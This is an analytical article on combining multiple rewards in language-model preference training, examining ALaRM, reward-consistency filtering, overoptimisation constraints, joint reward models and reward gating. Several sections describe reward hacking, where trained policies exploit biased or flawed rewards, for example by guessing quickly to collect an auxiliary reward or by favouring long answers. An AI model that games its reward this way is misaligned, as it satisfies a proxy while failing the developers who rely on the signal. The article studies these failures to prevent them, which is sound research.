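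| First half of training | Second half of training |
|---|---|
| General | Specific |
| General | General and specific |
| Specific | General |
| Specific | General and specific |
| General and specific | General and specific |

Comparing the first and third rows would show the effect of order when the policy drops the earlier reward, and comparing the second and fourth would show it when the policy keeps that reward. The last row is flat training. Two more runs, each on a single reward, would help separate forgetting from rigidity.

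Every run should measure its KL penalty from the same original model, since resetting the reference between stages lets the policy move further from it. Developers would also need several random seeds, scores for both objectives after each half, and a judge not used in the training rewards. If training ran long enough to reach the optimum, the second, fourth and fifth runs would end with the same policy, so any difference between them after a realistic amount of training would be the effect of the order.

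## What happens when the general reward is wrong?

Giving one reward priority makes sense only if that reward is reliable. ALaRM uses its holistic reward to choose the aspect reward, to select which responses receive it, and to score every response, so a mistake in the holistic reward can affect training at all three steps.

The harm from a wrong general reward depends on whether its errors are random or systematic. Random errors, or noise, point in different directions, so they largely cancel out over thousands of responses. A systematic error, or bias, pushes training the same way on every prompt, as when a reward model consistently undervalues relevance. ALaRM argues for a second reward on the basis of noise.

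### Agreement can favour the wrong aspect

ALaRM keeps the candidate aspect that agrees most often with the holistic reward. This reduces conflict between the rewards, but if the holistic reward is biased, ALaRM may discard the aspect that would correct the bias.

In this invented example, true quality is the sum of accuracy and relevance, which are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The holistic reward gives accuracy its full weight but relevance only a fifth of its proper weight. The scores have no random error.

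| Reward | Candidate's disagreement with the holistic reward | Pairs that the reward ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic alone | – | 18.7% |
| Holistic plus accuracy | 6.3% | 21.8% |
| Holistic plus relevance | 43.7% | 2.9% |

ALaRM's test would select accuracy, but this makes the ranking worse because the holistic reward already gives accuracy too much weight. The test would reject relevance, which corrects almost all the errors.

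If the holistic reward instead weights both aspects correctly but has random errors as large as the variation in either aspect, it ranks 19.6% of pairs wrongly. Adding either aspect reduces this to 16.7%. Agreement is then a sensible test, because the aspect with the more accurate scorer will tend to agree with the holistic reward more often.

ALaRM can't distinguish these situations because it compares the rewards only with each other. A developer could tell them apart with a small set of trusted human comparisons, by checking which candidate reward most improves the ranking when added to the holistic reward. But this would require new labels, which ALaRM's test doesn't need.

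The gate adds a problem that these figures don't include. A relevance reward can't help a highly relevant response if the biased holistic score keeps that response below the threshold.

### ALaRM's two judges disagree

Lai and colleagues found signs of such a bias when they trained four question-answering policies, each with a different candidate aspect. They compared the policies using the holistic reward model (UltraRM) and GPT-3.5. The table shows each policy's average win rate against the other three.

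| Aspect added above the threshold | Wins according to UltraRM | Wins according to GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality (selected by ALaRM) | **51.93%** | 54.74% |
| Relevance | 46.89% | **55.44%** |
| Completeness | 49.51% | 44.97% |
| Length | 51.67% | 44.84% |

GPT-3.5's slight preference for relevance over factuality means little. GPT-3.5 chose relevance in 51.05% of direct comparisons, with a spread of 1.01 points over three runs. If that spread is a standard deviation, the 95% interval runs from about 48.5% to 53.6%, which includes 50%.

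The disagreement over relevance and length is much clearer. UltraRM preferred the policy trained with the length reward to the one trained with the relevance reward in 53.6% of comparisons, while GPT-3.5 preferred the relevance policy in 57.0%. Both results are well outside the variation between runs. In translation, both judges ranked the grammar policy first, but all the averages were within two points of 50%.

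UltraRM's high ranking for the length reward suggests a bias towards long answers. However, training on factuality alone in the main experiment produced the longest answers and the lowest UltraRM scores, which is evidence against that bias. GPT-3.5 may also be biased, since it ranked the policy trained only on the holistic reward last of the four main methods, and that policy wrote the shortest answers. Lai and colleagues do not report human comparisons, so we can't tell which model's rankings were more accurate.

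Lai and colleagues attribute the conflicting scores to "biases and flaws in the holistic reward", such as consistently overlooking or overvaluing some aspects. They don't address these flaws because they consider them separate from the inconsistency they set out to reduce. The two problems are separate in theory, but ALaRM's selection test measures agreement with the same reward they suspect of bias. UltraRM's result in the table is also weak support for choosing factuality, because ALaRM used UltraRM to make that choice.

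### Keeping only the comparisons that agree

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, apply a similar idea to training data. ALaRM discards whole objectives that conflict, while their method discards individual preference pairs. A pair is *reward-consistent* if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one on every objective:

$$r_j(x,y_c) > r_j(x,y_r) \quad \text{for every objective } j$$

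The expanded version, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (2026), reports that 60% of pairs in HelpSteer2 fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also proves that, in methods such as SPO, the two objectives' contributions to the update oppose each other on a pair if and only if the pair is inconsistent.

To test the idea, they took a model already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness with DPO. A safety classifier judged the new model's responses to harmful requests. For ordinary requests, GPT-4o compared the new model's answers with those of the model before any preference training.

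| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless responses | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only inconsistent original pairs | 43.1% | **74.1%** |
| Only consistent original pairs | **91.0%** | 43.4% |
| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Keeping only the consistent original pairs protected harmlessness but achieved just a fifth of the improvement in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset may be the reason. For the last row, they sampled eight new responses to each prompt and scored them together with the original two. From the consistent pairs, they selected the one with the largest difference in helpfulness. This recovered nearly all the improvement. Much of the conflict therefore came from the available examples rather than the objectives themselves.

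The choice of pairs also mattered more than SPO's protecting term. Replacing the original pairs with new, consistent ones raised the harmless rate by 28 points under DPO and 25 under SPO. Switching from DPO to SPO raised it by 6 points with the original pairs and 4 with the new ones.

The harmless rate still fell by 6 points with the new pairs. The proof covers the update on a single pair, but that update also changes responses to other prompts. The method also uses learned reward models to identify consistent pairs, and these models make mistakes.

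If both reward models are biased towards long answers, a longer but worse answer may be ranked higher on every objective. If only one is biased, it can rule out correct comparisons, because this method requires a pair to satisfy every reward model. Agreement between rewards therefore helps to avoid trade-offs but does not show that either reward is right.

### The point at which more reward does harm

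A good reward model can still fail if a policy trains on it for too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied this using a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled the training data for a second, imperfect reward model, so the researchers could compare the two models' scores as they optimised a policy against the second.

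Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended this work to several rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As the ground truth, they used an average of other measures of language quality and diversity.

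They first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. The ground-truth score rose, then fell as the reward continued to increase. They call the reward value at the peak the *proxy point*. To find the best combination, they fitted a surface to the results from both sets of runs. The surface peaked at reward values that differed from the two proxy points, which they attribute to correlation between the rewards. A developer therefore can't reliably find each reward's limit separately and then apply both.

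Their remedy is to train each reward up to its proxy point $\theta_i$ and no further. As in Safe RLHF, the weight $\mu_i$ on each reward changes during training:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \alpha\big(\theta_i - \mathbb{E}[r_i]\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, and the weight falls once the average reward exceeds its target. If the constraint requires the reward to equal the target, the weight can become negative and push an excessive reward back down. Moskovitz and colleagues report that this improved the ground-truth score.

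ALaRM's holistic reward has no upper limit. Capping it at an estimated proxy point, the value beyond which it stops being useful, would let the aspect reward guide training from there. Nobody has tested ALaRM with such a cap.

The constraint that failed in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments does not test such a cap, because its weight could not fall below zero and so never pushed the policy back towards longer answers.

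Moskovitz and colleagues find proxy points either by fitting a surface to several complete runs or by searching during a single run. Both methods require repeated ground-truth measurements, so they are hard to apply to tasks that people can't judge reliably.

### Repairing the general reward itself

Instead of adding aspect rewards during policy training, a developer can use aspect labels to train a better general reward model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper published at ICLR 2026, do this with a single network that has two outputs. One gives an overall score $r_s$, and the other gives a list of scores $r_m$ for aspects such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. They train both together by minimising

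$$-\log \sigma\big(r_s(x,y_c) - r_s(x,y_r)\big) + \big\|r_m(x',y') - a\big\|^2$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is the squared difference between the predicted aspect scores and the human or AI ratings $a$. The two terms can use different prompts and responses, so a small set of detailed ratings can supplement a large set of simple comparisons.

The main test used prompts from a different dataset than the reward model's training comparisons. A 2-billion-parameter policy was trained on the rewards with PPO. In a separate *best-of-n* test, the policy generated up to 405 answers to each prompt and the reward model selected one. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the results.

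Existing defences were unreliable. One that also trained the reward model to generate text improved gold scores under PPO but lowered them in best-of-n as the number of answers grew. Another, which separated quality from length, did the opposite. Averaging an overall reward model with a separately trained aspect model beat both defences under PPO but did worse than an ordinary overall reward model in best-of-n. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a weak aspect model can become a bottleneck, which is a risk for any method that adds inaccurate aspect scores.

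The joint model did best in both tests. Using its overall score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the aspect scores, so the benefit came largely from training on aspect ratings, not from including aspect scores in the policy's reward. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter reward model, the ordinary version showed no clear over-optimisation either, although the joint one still scored higher.

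Zhang and colleagues explain the success of the overall score with a theorem. Writing $\bar r_m$ for the average of the aspect scores, it gives positive constants for which

$$\bar r_m(x,y) \ge c\,r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

A high overall score then guarantees a minimum average aspect score. The proof assumes that aspect ratings and overall scores are positively correlated, which is reasonable for most data but may fail for an aspect that a biased reward undervalues. The inequality is also weak without a limit on $\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes both scores are bounded, so a large enough $\varepsilon$ would satisfy the inequality even if the scores were unrelated. The guarantee also covers only the average, so one aspect can still score very poorly.

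The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. But the gold model is itself a preference model that gives one overall score, and the experiments can't detect any bias it shares with the reward models.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) address bias towards length and style without using aspect labels. Their reward model adds up a set of non-negative factors, and its training favours keeping most of them close to zero. They report less over-optimisation than with standard reward models. However, a preference for fewer factors can't by itself identify the misleading ones, so length may remain a factor if annotators consistently choose longer answers.

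### A gate needs the right leader

Training can also go wrong because of how rewards are combined, even when each reward measures something the developer wants. Li and colleagues define *multi-reward hacking* as a case in which the policy with the highest combined reward is worse, by the developer's true standard, than a policy with a lower combined reward.

In the full version of their model, a quick guess and a serious attempt each earn both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise, a guess earns only the auxiliary reward, and an attempt has probability $\rho$ of earning only the primary one. Their theorem covers rules that treat the two rewards identically and give one success a higher score than none. Under these rules, if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually leads to guessing from any starting point.

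For example, let $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. Under an equal sum, a guess earns 1.10 on average and an attempt 1.01, so training favours guesses. But if the developer values the primary reward nine times as much as the auxiliary one, a guess is worth 0.19 and an attempt 0.83.

The theorem does not cover a sum with a small auxiliary weight, because that sum treats the rewards differently. The argument against small weights therefore relies on their experiments and on calculations they call "not a theorem".

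Their proof that a gate favours serious attempts assumes that the gate is on the primary reward. Swapping the rewards in the same argument shows the danger of gating on the wrong one. If the gate is on the auxiliary reward, a guess always passes, while an attempt earns nothing unless it succeeds on both rewards. Training then favours guesses even if every attempt succeeds at the primary task, and changing the size of the bonus can't prevent this. With a weighted sum, a developer could at least give the mistaken reward less weight.

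A gate is therefore a good defence against a flawed auxiliary reward, and further experiments confirm this. In one, the auxiliary reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 10.8% of problems after training on the equal sum, compared with 58.5% with the gate and 59.3% after training on correctness alone. In another, Li and colleagues rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together. The models kept 82% and 90% of the accuracy from correctness-only training with the gate, but only about 5% with the sum.

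To choose the leader automatically, Li and colleagues measure how far each reward alone moves the policy per token. In eight tests, the auxiliary rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did.

Dividing the divergence by answer length may have determined which reward came out ahead in some of those tests. For the smaller model, the divergence per token was 3.47 with the brevity reward and 0.29 with the correctness reward. If the answers were about nine and 300 tokens long, respectively, the totals per answer would be about 31 and 87, and the brevity reward would have the smaller total. Li and colleagues use the per-token figure to make answers of different lengths comparable.

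Every test also compared correctness with an artificial shortcut. A biased holistic reward might be harder to detect. It could favour slightly longer or more flattering answers that the original model already writes often, so training on it might change the policy very little. A good reward might cause a larger shift if the original model lacked the quality it measures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small shift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward.

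Another option is to put no reward first, which avoids relying on one general reward. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) penalises differences between a response's rewards when calculating its advantage, so that a high score on one objective makes up less for a low score on another. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, RVPO scored 0.254 with a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.207 for GDPO, averaged over five runs. However, the penalty gives more influence to whichever reward is lowest, so a faulty scorer that gives good answers low marks could do more damage than in an ordinary average.

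### Can ALaRM help people supervise work they cannot judge?

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems reliably even on work that people can't easily judge. Lai and colleagues present ALaRM as a possible step towards it. They argue that narrow aspects are easier to assess than overall quality, so aspect rewards could provide more reliable guidance within the limits of human ability. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed more often about specific errors than about overall preferences, which supports the claim that narrow aspects are easier to assess.

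ALaRM's experiments showed only that training a policy on an existing general reward model together with one existing aspect scorer could somewhat improve its results in automatic evaluations. The tasks were question answering and translation. Both can be difficult to judge, but competent people can check an answer against its source passages or compare a translation with the original.

Neither experiment tested whether ALaRM works when the people who supply the training judgements can't recognise a good result. Lai and colleagues also didn't vary the quality of the holistic reward or measure whether the aspect reward corrected the holistic reward's mistakes. They acknowledge that each task needs specially designed rewards, which makes the method harder to extend. For example, the factuality scorer relies on source passages, which may not exist for a question beyond expert knowledge.

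Another difficulty is that ALaRM gives priority to the holistic reward, which is the less reliable signal on hard tasks if people judge narrow aspects more reliably than overall quality. Nemotron-Cascade's instruction-following stage reverses this order by requiring a response to pass an automatic check before its general quality counts. This is only a partial solution, since a narrow check can't measure everything that matters. It is safest where failing the check makes a response unacceptable, however good it is otherwise.

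A direct test of the claim about scalable oversight would use a task that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would supply the overall preferences and the aspect labels, and experts would assess the trained policies without providing any training data. The test would compare ALaRM with training on each reward alone, a well-tuned sum, and gates in both directions. The claim would have real support if experts rated ALaRM's policy above the others and its advantage grew as the non-experts' overall judgements became less reliable.
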